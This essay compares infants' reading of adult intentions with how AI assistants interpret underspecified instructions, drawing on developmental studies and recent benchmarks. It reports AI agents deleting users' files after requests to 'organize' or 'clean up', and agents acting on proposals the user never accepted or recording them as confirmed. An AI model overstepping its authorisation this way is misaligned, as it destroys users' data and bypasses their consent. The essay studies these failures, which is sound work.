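# What children's reading of adult intentions suggests about how AI follows instructions

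## What a request leaves unsaid, for a child and for a language model

Instruction following means doing what someone wants based on what they say. People leave out much of what they want, so the listener has to infer the rest. Developmental psychologists have studied how this ability develops for about fifty years, starting with babies who cannot yet talk. Companies that build AI assistants now face a similar problem. Their products are language models, which learn to continue text and then, with further training, to act as assistants that carry out instructions. Many people also use them as agents that edit files, send messages or run programs over many steps. Misreading a question usually wastes about a minute, but an agent that misreads an instruction can do irreversible damage.

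OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, gives an example of a misunderstood task in which a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. Deleting them satisfies the literal request, and it may even be what the user wants if the computer is about to be recycled. More likely the user wants the icons sorted into folders, the old installers removed, or a presentable screen for a video call in five minutes. If a parent says the same thing to a child, "desktop" may mean the top of a desk that needs wiping.

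All of these readings fit the dictionary definitions of the four words. The instruction is therefore underspecified, meaning that it leaves open something the listener must settle in order to carry it out. The listener settles it by using knowledge of the speaker and the occasion.

Futurism reported that Nick Davidov, a developer, asked Anthropic's agent Claude Cowork to "organize" his wife's desktop. By Davidov's account, it wiped out nearly two decades of family memories. Anyone trying to prevent another such loss needs to know whether the agent took "organize" to include deleting files or understood the request and made a mistake carrying it out, and the damage alone does not show which.

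### Which thing, and what for

In *A New Look at Infant Pointing*, Tomasello, Carpenter and Liszkowski distinguish two things a listener has to work out: what someone is referring to and why. In their example, two people are walking down a street and talking about the weather when one stops and points at a bicycle leaning against a tree. His companion doesn't know what he is pointing at, since it could be the whole bicycle, its unusual seat, its colour or the metal. Even if he is plainly pointing at the whole bicycle, she doesn't know why. Perhaps she has been looking for one like it, or he wants her to steal it, or he is warning her that her ex-boyfriend is nearby.

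Tomasello and colleagues call the pointing person's wish to direct another person's attention to a particular thing his *referential intention*. What he wants that person to know, do or feel as a result is his *social intention*. In a request, the social intention serves the speaker's purpose, which is what the speaker wants to achieve by asking. A listener can identify the right thing but misunderstand the purpose. This mistake is easy to make on a computer, because the exact name of a file or folder often leaves no doubt about which one the user means, but doesn't indicate what the user wants done with it.

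The same gesture at the same object can even mean opposite things. Suppose a man points out some keys to a woman. If both know that she is looking for them, he is helping her, but if both know that he is looking for them, he is asking her to fetch them. The meaning depends on their common ground, which is what both know and take each other to know, often because they experienced it together.

The "take each other to know" part matters because a fact can be true and relevant and still be no guide to what a speaker means. Suppose the woman in the street has been thinking of buying special tyres, has told nobody, and the bicycle happens to have them. She will not conclude that he is pointing at the tyres, because he has no way of knowing that she wants any (unless, as Tomasello and colleagues allow, he has read her secret diary). An assistant that can search a user's old email could go wrong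 in a similar way, because it may have relevant facts that the user never thought of as part of the conversation.

Anthropic draws a related line for its own model, Claude. In *Claude's Constitution*, a long statement of the values and behaviour the company wants, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) distinguish a user's immediate desires from the final goals behind them. They want Claude to read requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may well want several, so giving only one would be literal compliance, which means doing exactly what the words say when the speaker evidently wanted something more or different. Someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want its content rewritten. Rewriting it would be overreach, which means acting on a guess about the speaker's purpose beyond what the speaker asked for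 or would approve. Knowing the purpose doesn't justify doing everything that would serve it. A user who wants one bug fixed presumably wants the whole program to work, but Askell and colleagues want Claude to point out the other bugs without necessarily fixing them.

### What a child has to go on

Some of a child's common ground comes from joint attention, in which two people attend to the same thing and each knows the other is too. According to Tomasello and colleagues, infants begin to point things out at around 11 to 12 months. By about their first birthday, they follow an adult's pointing to something distant and look back at the adult to check. From 14 months, they can use a game they are playing with the adult to work out why the adult is pointing.

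A child also needs to notice that a message is meant for her. Signals that tell her so, such as eye contact or the sound of her own name, are called ostensive cues, and babies are sensitive to some of them soon after birth. *Recognizing Communicative Intentions in Infancy*, by Csibra, describes an experiment in which three-day-old babies could look at a photograph of a face gazing straight at them or one of a face looking away. They preferred the direct gaze, and none showed the opposite preference. Csibra lists two other cues that work on young infants, the high, swooping speech that adults use with them and responses that take turns with whatever the baby does. On this account, a baby can recognise that somebody is telling her something well before she can tell what it is, much as an adult can when a stranger speaks to them in a foreign language. Researchers disagree more about what infants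 conclude from being addressed.

Selective trust means believing some informants over others because of their record, knowledge or motives. The best-known experiments on it tested older children, aged three and four. It would also be useful to an AI agent. What a user types into a chat window is nearly always meant for the assistant, but the text an agent reads while it works comes from many people, some of whom may be trying to fool it. OpenAI lists among the dangers that an assistant will obey malicious instructions a third party has hidden in a website.

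### How a model comes to follow instructions

Developers first train a language model to predict text, repeatedly adjusting it so that it gets better at guessing what comes next in an enormous collection of writing. Anthropic says it trained Claude Fable 5 on a mix of public material from the internet, other public and private datasets, and synthetic data. The collection is full of people asking for things and other people responding, though nobody is teaching the model to obey at this stage. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that a model learns in this way to simulate many different characters, and that later training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant.

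In that later training, the developers first show the model good responses to many kinds of request and train it to produce more like them. Then, in the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose the better of two answers to the same request. A separate program, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the developers adjust the assistant towards answers that the reward model scores highly.

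Much of this rating is now automatic. TDWI (2026), a training organisation for data professionals, describes a method called constitutional AI, in which the model criticises its own draft against a set of written principles and revises it. The revised drafts become training examples. Another model, instead of a person, then judges which of two answers fits the principles better.

The rater usually isn't the person who needed the desktop cleaned, so when a request is ambiguous, the rater has to guess its purpose from the same few words the assistant had. This kind of training therefore presumably favours the reading that would suit most people, which is a sensible default but wrong for the user with the appointment at the recycler.

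When a real request arrives, the model has the text of the conversation and any standing instructions from the company that runs the product. It may also have images, stored notes from earlier sessions, and the results of its tools, such as a list of the files in a folder. It usually doesn't share a physical setting with the user, whereas a child in the kitchen has heard the doorbell and can see that her father is in a hurry. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that the assistant can rely only on what it can observe in the current interaction, and rarely knows the user's full situation or intent.

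Technology Networks' *Toddlers Still Learn Language Faster Than AI*, a summary of work led by the psycholinguist Caroline Rowland, contrasts children, who learn through sight, sound, touch and movement, with models, which learn mainly from static text. This difference in learning doesn't determine how much information either has when a particular request comes. An agent can open the folder and identify tax returns and wedding photographs, which most toddlers couldn't do. But the agent and the user don't share this context, because the user didn't watch the agent look and may not know what it found.

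### Information, inference and action

If a model gets a request wrong that a small child would have got right, the mistake could have happened in at least three places, each with a different remedy.

To test whether a model lacks information the child used, we can supply that information, in words or pictures, and see whether the mistake goes away. If it does, the remedy is to give the model more context, let it look around, or have it ask the user. But whoever writes a description that mentions the doorbell and the hurry has already picked out what matters for the model. The child had to do that herself, among many irrelevant things in the kitchen.

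Researchers can test whether a model is able to infer what a speaker most likely wants by giving it the relevant information and asking. But the famous experiments on children are described in textbooks and on many web pages, so a model may recognise the story and recall the ending. Altered versions are a better test for this reason.

A model may infer what a user wants but fail to act on that inference. It might answer, if asked, that no one would want their photographs deleted, and then delete them during a long job. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* covered several cases of lost data in July 2026. The investor Matt Shumer, who had given the agent full access to a Mac, said that it removed "almost ALL" of the files. OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5.6 had warned that the model could be overly persistent and assume that actions were permitted unless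 explicitly prohibited. An agent with that habit could overreach even if it could describe what the user wanted. Showing that this happened would require giving the same model both the question and the task and comparing the results.

OpenAI makes a similar division when it explains why it writes detailed rules. Some rules make up for what a model cannot see, and others for what it cannot work out. OpenAI says the need for the second kind is shrinking as models improve. But better inference does not by itself help a model that was never told about the recycler, and a more capable agent can do more damage when it acts on a wrong reading. Separately, OpenAI concedes that a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations.

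Psychologists also have difficulty telling whether a baby has misunderstood an adult or has understood but failed to act accordingly. In *What or where?* (Tauzin, Srdoc and Mueller, 2025), an experimenter pointed at one of two toys, then swapped them in full view of 14-month-olds. The babies tended to choose the toy that was now on the side she had pointed to. They may have taken the point to mean a place, or they may have known which toy she meant but been unable to stop themselves from reaching to that side. The tendency disappeared when the experimenter wore dark glasses and did not address the babies, which the second explanation does not easily account for.

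### How far to trust the infant studies

Much of what psychologists believe about children under two is based on small groups of babies who cooperated with the researchers. *Six solutions for more reliable infant research* (Byers-Heinlein, Bergmann and Savalei, 2022) describes studies in the field as often underpowered, meaning too small or too noisy to detect a real effect reliably.

Experiments with young children can exclude many of those tested. For their first experiment, Tauzin and colleagues kept 24 infants and excluded 29. Three of the 29 were too fussy, and 24 had failed during the warm-up to choose the toy that the experimenter pointed at twice in a row. The rule is reasonable, since a baby who ignores pointing can't show much about what pointing means to her, but it means the finding is about babies who already followed points. Such losses are not unusual. *A two-lab direct replication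 attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)* revisits a well-known experiment on whether two-year-olds expect a person to act on a false belief. The original team tested 36 children and analysed 20. The replicators planned to test 160 so that they would have 40 left after exclusions.

For now, the claim that babies notice when someone is addressing them is better supported than the claim that they judge people's characters. *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* (McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) reviews ten years of ManyBabies, a consortium of more than 800 researchers who run the same infant experiments in many laboratories. Babies' preference for infant-directed speech held up across 67 laboratories, although a handful of them found the reverse. The preference was stronger in babies growing up with North American English, the language of the recordings. Earlier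 work had also suggested that infants prefer a character who helps another up a hill to one who pushes it back down. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (Lucca and colleagues, 2025) repeated that experiment in 37 laboratories and found that 49.34% of infants chose the helper, which is close to chance. McMillan and colleagues note that the idea itself could be wrong, or that the particular method or even some effect of the pandemic could explain the result.

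We can infer little about any one child from even a solid group result. Tauzin and colleagues scored each baby from −1, for always choosing the place, to +1, for always choosing the toy. The average was −0.17, a slight but statistically reliable lean towards the place. Fifteen babies leaned towards the place, three towards the toy and six neither way. A baby's scores may also change over time. *Stability in Infant Rule‐Learning?* reports a study that tested infants twice, six months apart, on distinguishing simple patterns, and found no clear sign that those who scored high the first time did so again.

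These doubts are most serious for the youngest children, because researchers must infer what they understand from a glance or a reach. Children of three and over can follow instructions and answer questions, so their behaviour is easier to interpret, although small samples are still a problem. The doubts also affect how to compare children fairly with a model. "Fourteen-month-olds understand this" normally means that a couple of dozen of them, as a group, did better than chance. A model can be given the same request a thousand times, and people tend to remember its serious mistakes, such as deleting photographs. A model that gets a request wrong one time in ten may still be doing better than the toddlers, so the comparison has to be between error rates.

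## The pointing study and the use of shared experience

An infant who uses a game to interpret an adult's pointing may be so absorbed in the game that she connects it with whatever anyone points at, without considering the adult. Liebal, Behne and colleagues (2009), in *Infants use shared experience to interpret pointing gestures*, tested this by having each infant play two games with two different adults.

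The first game was a puzzle with five holes but only four pieces. The adult, unable to find the fifth, left the room saying they would carry on later. A second adult played a tidying game with the infant on the other side of the room, tossing objects from the floor into a basket. Near the end, she secretly put an orange cardboard triangle on the floor, halfway between the two games. It could have been the missing puzzle piece or one more thing to tidy up. The puzzle partner came back in, and one of the two adults called the infant's name, said "Oh, there!" and pointed at the triangle for four seconds. An observer who did not know which adult had played which game watched every point and could not tell from any of them which game the adult meant.

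Most of the 18-month-olds took the triangle to the puzzle when the puzzle partner pointed, and most put it in the basket when the tidying partner pointed. The 14-month-olds often put the triangle into one game or the other, but their choice of game did not depend on who had pointed.

The final sample had 24 infants of each age, and each infant had only one trial. Liebal and colleagues excluded eight 18-month-olds and twenty-four 14-month-olds, twelve of whom had lost interest in one of the games. They suspected that remembering two new games and two partners was too much at 14 months, so they tried a simpler version with 30 infants of each age.

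This time there was only the tidying game. When three objects remained, either the infant's tidying partner or a second adult who had just walked in pointed at a new object. The infants had already played with this second adult, using other toys. Each infant had one trial with each adult. Eleven of the 14-month-olds put the object in the basket for their partner, and five did so for the second adult. Among the 18-month-olds, 14 did so for their partner and eight for the second adult.

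Most infants did the same thing for both adults, so the finding depends on the six in each age group who did not. All 12 tidied for the partner and not for the newcomer. Within one age group, a six-to-zero split would happen by chance about 3% of the time. That is reasonable evidence that some 14-month-olds can use shared experience this way, though it hardly shows that the typical one does.

### Why a self-centred infant would behave differently

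When the puzzle partner pointed, most of the 18-month-olds, who had just finished tidying, went back to a puzzle they had abandoned some minutes earlier. If they had thought only about their own current activity, they would have put the triangle in the basket whoever pointed. In the simpler version, the infants had been doing the same thing before each point, so their own activity cannot explain why their responses depended on who pointed. Shyness is also an unlikely explanation, because most of them did something with the object when the newcomer pointed, such as picking it up or showing it to her.

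The sight of the puzzle partner may simply remind the infant of the puzzle. Liebal and colleagues reply that both adults were in the room whenever either of them pointed. This doesn't rule out the explanation, because an infant presumably pays more attention to the adult calling her name. A 2008 experiment by Moll and others gives them better evidence. An adult held out her hand towards three objects and asked for "it", and fourteen-month-olds gave her the one they had earlier shared with her in a special way. They didn't if they had only watched her explore it by herself, although this should have linked her to the object in their minds just as well.

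That experiment was about which object an adult wants, as was one by Ganea and Saylor (2007), which Liebal and colleagues also summarise. In Ganea and Saylor's experiment, an adult asked 15- and 18-month-olds "Can you get it for me?", and the infants handed over whichever of two objects they had previously searched for with her. They didn't do this when a newcomer asked the same thing. But in the pointing study the object was obvious, and the infants had to work out what the adult wanted done with it.

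Infants can also use what an adult has missed to work out what she means. Tomasello and Haberl (2003) had 12- and 18-month-olds play with two toys with an adult, who then left while the infant played with a third. She came back, looked at all three on a tray and asked excitedly for "that one". The infants tended to give her the toy that was new to her, though all three were equally familiar to them. If she had stayed in the room, they chose at random. In *Infants Determine Others' Focus of Attention by Pragmatics and Exclusion* (Moll, Koring and colleagues, 2006), an adult exclaimed over a toy she had just played with for 70 seconds. In about a third of these trials, 18-month-olds looked around the room, apparently for something else that might have excited her. They did this half as often when the toy was new to her.

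At 14 months, infants seem to keep track of what an adult knows only if they were involved when she learned it. Moll, Carpenter and Tomasello repeated the three-toy experiment in *Fourteen-month-olds know what others experience only in joint engagement* (2007). This time the adult never touched the first two toys, but looked at them and talked about them with the infant. The infants later gave her the third toy more often than expected by chance. In a second version, 36 other infants watched the adult share the first two toys with an assistant, and chose no better than chance.

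The infants who watched from the side had been paying attention. Among the infants whose looking Moll and colleagues measured, those who watched from the side looked at the adult for about 27 of the 30 seconds she spent with each toy, while those who shared the toys with her looked at her for about five seconds out of 60. The versions of the experiment also differed in timing and in where the adult stood, so joint attention may not be the whole explanation. By 18 months, infants can learn what an adult knows by watching her handle toys on her own.

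### Whether models can follow a finger or a glance

The infants in the pointing study could at least see which object the adult meant. Vision-language models, which take in images as well as text, still do this unreliably. In *Do MLLMs Understand Pointing?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested them on first-person pictures of a hand pointing at something, like those smart glasses would take. The wording of the questions ranged from "the object I am pointing at" to just "this". People answered about 96% correctly, Gemini 3 Pro 62% and GPT-5.2 Instant 59%, where guessing would have scored 30%. The models tended to choose an object that was near the hand or eye-catching instead of following the line of the finger. Gemini 3 Pro reached 72% on the real photographs alone, with the simulated scenes excluded.

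Models have similar trouble with video. *Do You See What I Am Pointing At?* (Choi, Miles and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user points at two black pots and both GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL-32B wrongly describe them as different colours.

Models also have difficulty with gaze. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Mistake Head Orientation for Gaze Direction*, took 1,360 photographs of a man at a table looking at one of up to four objects. In some, his head faced one object while his eyes were on another. The models, which included GPT-5.2, relied largely on the direction of his head to judge where he was looking. This works for most photographs on the internet but fails when someone glances sideways at the thing they mean. *Eyes on VLM* (2026) reports that general models are still far worse than specialised gaze-tracking systems at locating what a person is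 looking at, though they come much closer at judging social gaze, such as whether two people are looking at each other.

The picture contains the information, but the model fails to extract it. More examples seem to help. When Li and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-VL-8B on simulated pointing scenes, its score rose from 58% to 78%. The weakness should matter most to someone wearing smart glasses or working beside a robot. It should matter less to a user who types the name of a file, because the name already identifies what the user means.

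### Matching baskets with a model

Common ground should make a conversation shorter as it goes on. Psychologists have long measured this with a matching game, in which one player describes pictures that have no obvious names and the other picks them out. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, ran the game with people and GPT-5.2 in every combination of roles. The describer had 12 pictures of baskets in a certain order, and the matcher had the same 12 plus four extras. They exchanged typed messages until the matcher had put the baskets in order. Each pair played four rounds, with the same baskets in a different order each time. Eighty-nine pairs completed the game.

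Pairs of people got about 80% of the baskets right in the first round and over 90% by the last, while using fewer and fewer words. One pair settled on "scary rodent" as a basket's name. One player referred to "the one we worked hard on last time", which would have been useless to anyone but their partner.

Two copies of GPT-5.2 began at 92% accuracy and fell to 77%. They used about three times as many words as the human pairs in the first round and did not use fewer later. When GPT-5.2 described the baskets to a person, accuracy started at around 85% and dropped by an average of 15 points a round. Although the model had the full record of what both players had typed, it sometimes added new details to a description that had already worked, and in later rounds it occasionally described the baskets in the wrong order.

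Zeng and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.2 showed no hint of any ability to build common ground. Their own follow-up games make this look too strong. In the main experiment they had turned off the model's reasoning, the working-out it can do before it replies, so that people would not have to wait. They later had GPT-5.2 play with another copy of itself at several settings:

| GPT-5.2's reasoning | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
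|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (18 pairs) | 92% | 90% | 84% | 77% |
| Low | 100% | 92% | 100% | 92% |
| Medium | 92% | 92% | 100% | 92% |
| High | 92% | 92% | 83% | 100% |

With some reasoning, the steady decline disappears. Accuracy doesn't rise either, but pairs that start with 11 or 12 of 12 baskets right have almost no room to improve. Zeng and colleagues ran each of these settings only once or twice, so the differences between them mean little. The better evidence that the pairs didn't build common ground is that they stayed as wordy as before, so they had not developed any shorthand.

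Other results are mixed. Zeng and colleagues describe an experiment by Jones and others (2026) in which pairs played 50 rounds and learned after each one whether they had been right. Pairs of models did improve, and their wording became more consistent. Pairs of a person and a model did badly, even when the experimenters told the model to be brief the way people are. What two copies of a model learn to do together evidently does not carry over to a human partner.

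A good score doesn't prove that the players understood each other, as Imai, İnan and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring How (Not Just Whether) VLMs Build Common Ground*. In their game, each player has three photographs and must discover which ones the partner has too. GPT-4.1, playing against itself, scored 15.0 out of 18, close to the human average of 16.6. But it often copied its partner's answers, which raises the score whenever both players happen to have the same right answers. It also used about 800 words in 15 turns, while people used 338 words in 74 turns, saying a little and seeing whether it had worked before saying more.

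Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LVLMs are Bad at Overhearing Human Referential Communication*, gave seven models transcripts of such games, in which ten human pairs matched pictures of baskets and dogs. The recordings were made in 2001 and had never been published, so the models could not have seen them in training. The human players had matched every picture correctly. Gemini 2.0 Flash reached the highest average in any round, 76.5%, and no model improved consistently as it read more rounds by the same pair. Telling the models the right answers after each round made no significant difference.

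Overhearing is harder for people too. In a 1989 experiment by Schober and Clark, which Wang and colleagues use for comparison, human eavesdroppers were about 80% accurate at first and about 90% accurate by the fourth round. The models were trying to identify a basket, so their results are hard to compare with those of Moll's 14-month-olds, who learned nothing useful about what an adult knew from watching two adults share a toy. The results for GPT-5.2 also suggest that taking part in the conversation is not enough to make a model build common ground the way people do.

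### What changes when both can see the work

People who can see the same workspace don't have to put everything into words. In *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) had 40 people each solve a series of puzzles with GPT-4.1. One partner could see the finished pattern and gave instructions, and the other had to choose four of 24 pieces and place them. For half the pairs, the partner giving instructions also received a snapshot of the work so far.

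Pairs with the snapshot solved significantly more puzzles. Neither group improved over the four trials, although the same four pieces kept coming up. In one exchange, a person told the model to place a cream piece and then to rotate it 90 degrees. In the next puzzle, the person asked for the cream piece and had to ask for the same rotation again. Poelitz and colleagues count this as a forgotten correction.

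When two people can't see each other's work, they normally compensate by talking and checking more. But pairs that included GPT-4.1 made fewer clarifications and corrections without a shared view than with one. In one case, the person placing the pieces asked "is that right?", and the model answered that it could not see their progress and went on to the next instruction. It could have asked for a description of the board to get the information it lacked.

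The people adapted more than the model did. Without a shared view, they tended to adopt the model's labels for the pieces, typing instructions such as "put ID0 on 0,0". The labels served as a kind of common ground, but the person had to remember them.

GPT-4.1 and the models that Imai and Wang tested are old by now. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro are more recent but not the latest, and newer models may well do better at these games. The memory tests in the next part use models from 2026, though mostly the smaller and cheaper ones.

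### Remembering a proposal nobody accepted

An assistant with a memory can store many facts about a user without recording what the two of them have agreed on. Suppose the assistant offers to decline all future cold sales pitches without asking. The user may say yes, or may ignore the offer and ask about something else. When another pitch arrives some weeks later, the assistant may have correctly recorded that the user dislikes sales pitches, which is true in either case. But it has permission to decline the pitch without asking only if the user said yes.

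The example is from Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*. They wrote 160 scenarios of this kind and placed them in simulated histories of 18 conversations spread over several months. In matched versions of a history, the assistant made the same proposal and later faced the same decision, and the only difference was whether the user had accepted. An agent earned credit for a pair only if it acted on the accepted proposal and asked before acting on the ignored one, so an agent that always acted or always asked would score zero.

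Across four models and several memory systems, the best score was 23%, and many were below 10%. The same systems can be good at remembering facts. With the same model, MemOS scored 75% on an existing test of whether an assistant keeps up with changes in what it knows about a user, but 11% on this one.

Agents were more likely to take an action merely because they had proposed it. When they could read the whole history, they were 23 to 44 percentage points more likely to take an action they had proposed and the user had ignored than one nobody had suggested.

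Chen and colleagues found that 46% of errors with the memory system LangMem arose because the stored notes no longer showed whether the user had agreed. With another system, A-Mem, 55% arose because the system did not retrieve evidence that was in its notes. Even agents that could read the full history got at most 14% of the pairs right.

So information is only part of the problem. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues gave the agent labels showing which proposals the user had accepted. DeepSeek's model, with reasoning switched on, scored 7% with the proposals alone and 73% with the labels added. It could act on an agreement that was labelled, but it seldom worked out from the conversation whether the user had agreed. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite stayed near zero even with the labels, which looks more like a failure to act on the information it was given.

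Memory can also make the problem worse by misrecording what happened. Chen and colleagues tested two complete personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, with their own memory systems. When these agents kept an ignored proposal in memory, they recorded it as confirmed information or as a fact about the user between 86% and 100% of the time. An agent that later reads such a note can't tell that the idea was its own.

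One fair objection to this test is that silence sometimes does mean yes. Chen and colleagues found that in real conversations with ChatGPT, users accepted 41% of the assistant's proposals only implicitly and did not respond to another 24%. In a supplementary test, their agents treated these two cases much alike. People would disagree about some of them too. But asking an unnecessary question when the user did agree does less harm than sending an email or canceling a meeting when they didn't.

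Chen and colleagues partly addressed this by adding a ledger that records who proposed each arrangement, whether the user accepted it and when it applies. They also added a check before any action with real consequences. With LangMem and the model Qwen3.8-Flash, the rate of unauthorised actions fell from 44% to 8%. The share of pairs in which the agent got both decisions right rose from 21% to 51%, so the ledger was better at preventing unwanted actions than at making the agent right in both cases.

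### Misreadings to expect

Suppose Priya and Tom share an assistant at work, and it has been helping Priya put together a grant application and helping Tom delete old files. Someone posts a link to a spreadsheet and writes "this one too". The message means that the spreadsheet belongs in the application if Priya sent it, but that it should be deleted if Tom did. The ambiguity is the same as in the pointing study, but a mistake has worse consequences. An assistant that keeps track of jobs but not of who asked for them will probably carry on with whatever it did last, which is the self-centred reading that the 18-month-olds avoided.

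Nobody seems to have tested exactly this. Chen and colleagues reviewed 34 tests of how models use past conversations and found only two in which the right answer depended on who was asking. An experimenter could easily copy Liebal's design by giving a model one job with each of two users, then the same ambiguous message from either user. If the model does the same thing whoever sends the message, the experimenter can add a note of who asked for which job and see whether that helps.

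After some months, a user is likely to have forgotten an offer she never answered, but the assistant may still have it recorded as her preference. Temporary permissions will probably cause trouble too. Chen and colleagues also tested proposals that the user had accepted only for certain situations, and the best agent both acted within those limits and asked outside them in 43% of cases. A user who let an assistant answer her messages while she was on holiday might therefore find it still answering them months later.

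Keeping the whole conversation may not solve this. When Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4o the transcripts of all four rounds of the basket game at once, its accuracy on the last round fell by 26 points. Newer models handle long texts better, but the agents that Chen and colleagues tested also did poorly when given the full history.

People refer back to things by how they came across them, as in "the café near the park we went to yesterday". In *Frame of Reference*, Mohapatra, Charlot and colleagues (2026) tested small open models on questions that used such references to ask about recorded conversations. In one set of conversations, two players had explored a building and told each other what they saw. When questions identified something by its location, Llama 3.1 8B answered 46% of them with the whole conversation, 34% with a summary, and 20% or less with the passages that seemed most relevant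 in a search. A summary may mention the café and the park but omit that they were near each other.

A user who writes "do it the way we fixed it last time" is relying on this sort of detail. If the detail is missing from the notes, the assistant should ask which fix she means. The puzzle and memory experiments suggest the assistant will often pick a plausible fix and carry on instead. Because the user remembers the fix and assumes the assistant does too, she has little reason to check.

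## The battery study and the reasons behind a request

In the pointing study, infants worked out what an adult wanted by remembering what they had done with her, but past experience doesn't always help. Suppose an office has two staplers, one at a woman's elbow and one by the door, and she asks a colleague to pass her the stapler. He will probably bring the one by the door, because she would have picked up the other one herself. *21-Month-olds understand the cooperative logic of requests* (Grosse, Moll and Tomasello, 2010) tested whether infants reason this way.

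An adult showed each infant a flashlight and two batteries that looked the same. One battery made the flashlight work and the other did not, so the infant had reason to think it mattered which one was used. The adult then sat on the floor behind one of two tables, and an assistant put a battery on each. The adult could easily reach the battery on her own table, but the other table was a metre and a half away. She picked up the flashlight, said that she still needed "the battery there" and asked the infant to give it to her. A visor hid her eyes, and the German word she used for "there" can refer to both near and distant things. The infant sat on a parent's lap, equally far from both tables.

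For one group of infants, the adult had a hand free. For a second group, she held the flashlight in one hand and a basket in the other, so she couldn't easily pick up either battery. She told a third group to take a battery and do it themselves, instead of asking them for help. Each group had 16 infants, and each infant had up to four trials with different objects, such as two keys for a locked box.

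Infants chose the far object in 49% of trials when the adult had a free hand, but in only 23% when her hands were full and 23% when she didn't ask for help. If the groups were alike, differences this large would occur less than 2% of the time.

### Why 49% is a shift and not a success

Infants choosing at random would also take the far battery half the time, so 49% doesn't mean that infants this age reliably understand such a request. The evidence is the difference between 49% and 23%. Infants normally preferred the battery on the adult's table, presumably because it was closer to her and to the flashlight, and fetching the other one meant a detour. A request from an adult with a free hand weakened that preference.

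Some infants seem to have changed their minds on the way. To check that parents had not steered their children, Grosse and colleagues looked at how six infants in each group walked to the tables. In the free-hand group, infants who changed direction ended up at the far object 67% of the time, compared with 27% for those who didn't. With only two tables, an infant who changed direction and ended up at the far one must have first headed towards the near one.

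A sceptic could still argue that the request merely puzzled the infants. It is a little odd for an adult to ask for help with something she could do herself, and puzzled infants might choose at random, which would also give about 50%. The experiment doesn't rule this out. A better test would use objects that attract infants equally. Infants who understood the request should then choose correctly well over half the time, while confused infants would stay at about half.

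### How a request changes the odds

Bayes' rule describes how much a request should change a listener's mind about what the speaker wants:

P(intention | request) ∝ P(request | intention) × P(intention)

The last term is the prior, which is how probable the intention seemed before the speaker said anything. The middle term is the likelihood, which is the probability that someone with that intention would make this request. The listener multiplies the two for every possible intention, then divides each result by the sum of the results so that the probabilities add up to one.

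Take 0.23 as the prior for the far battery, which leaves 0.77 for the near one. Suppose an adult with a free hand would ask for help 95% of the time if she wanted the far battery, but only 30% of the time if she wanted the near one:

- Far battery: 0.95 × 0.23 = 0.2185
- Near battery: 0.30 × 0.77 = 0.2310
- Probability of the far battery: 0.2185 ÷ (0.2185 + 0.2310) ≈ 0.49

When her hands are full, she needs help with either battery, so the two likelihoods are equal and the probability stays at 0.23.

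The 0.95 and the 0.30 are invented numbers that reproduce the result, and any other pair in the same ratio, such as 0.57 and 0.18, would work equally well. The ratio is about three to one, which is weak evidence. An infant with no initial preference would end up at 76% after the same request. An infant who started at 23% would reach 90% only if the adult were about thirty times as likely to ask for the far battery as for the near one.

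The ratio should be modest because, as Grosse and colleagues point out, adults constantly ask small children to hand them things the adults could more easily pick up themselves. A toddler who has often passed blocks to a parent has learned that a request doesn't always mean someone needs help.

The calculation also treats choices as beliefs. An infant may think the adult probably wants the far battery and still grab the near one. The infants who heard no request were choosing for themselves, so their 23% isn't an estimate of what anyone else wanted. An average of 49% could also come from some infants who nearly always fetched the far object and others who seldom did.

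### Helping the adult or saving effort

The infants responded differently to the same request depending on whether the adult had a free hand or her hands were full. This counts against the rival explanation that infants of this age respond to familiar phrases without thinking about the speaker's situation. The two scenes differed in one other way, though, because the adult with full hands first announced that she was coming over.

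Another rival explanation is that infants care about efficiency, not helping. On this account, the infant reasons that an adult who wanted the near battery would save effort by taking it herself, so she must mean the far one. When this reasoning gives no answer, the infant saves her own effort by taking the near battery. Grosse and colleagues object that this account doesn't explain how the infant decides whose effort to consider.

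Under Bayes' rule, the adult's effort and the infant's own convenience can both influence a single choice, without the infant having to switch from one to the other. The adult's effort affects how likely she is to ask, and the infant's convenience affects which battery the infant favours before anyone asks. So the efficiency account seems to survive this objection, and it is hard to tell from the experiment whether an infant wants to help or merely expects people to avoid needless work.

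Other evidence does suggest that infants take a partner's needs into account. In *Infants Produce Optimally Informative Points to Satisfy the Epistemic Needs of Their Communicative Partner*, Tauzin, Call and Gergely reversed the roles and had an adult ask 18-month-olds to point at the toy they wanted. When another toy stood in front of it, the infants changed their usual gesture so that the adult wouldn't pick the wrong one. When covers hid both toys, they pointed more carefully if the adult didn't know or was mistaken about where the toy was. Great apes in an earlier experiment also adjusted their pointing to the layout of the objects, but not to what the human partner knew.

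### Infants and neural networks watching shapes

Infants can infer something from the trouble an adult takes only if they expect people not to take needless trouble. In *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023) tested 11-month-olds and neural networks for this expectation with the Baby Intuitions Benchmark, a set of short animations. In one of them, a shape repeatedly goes round obstacles to reach an object. Then the obstacles disappear or move, and the shape either takes an efficient path or repeats its old detour. The infants looked longer at the detour, and psychologists interpret longer looking as surprise. When a shape had always gone to the same one of two objects and the objects then swapped places, the infants also looked longer if it went to the other object. They apparently expected the shape to want a particular object rather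 than a particular place.

Three networks learned from thousands of similar animations to predict what would happen next, and the size of their errors was the measure of surprise. They predicted that the shape would drop its detour, even more strongly than the infants did. But none predicted that the shape would follow its favourite object to a new place.

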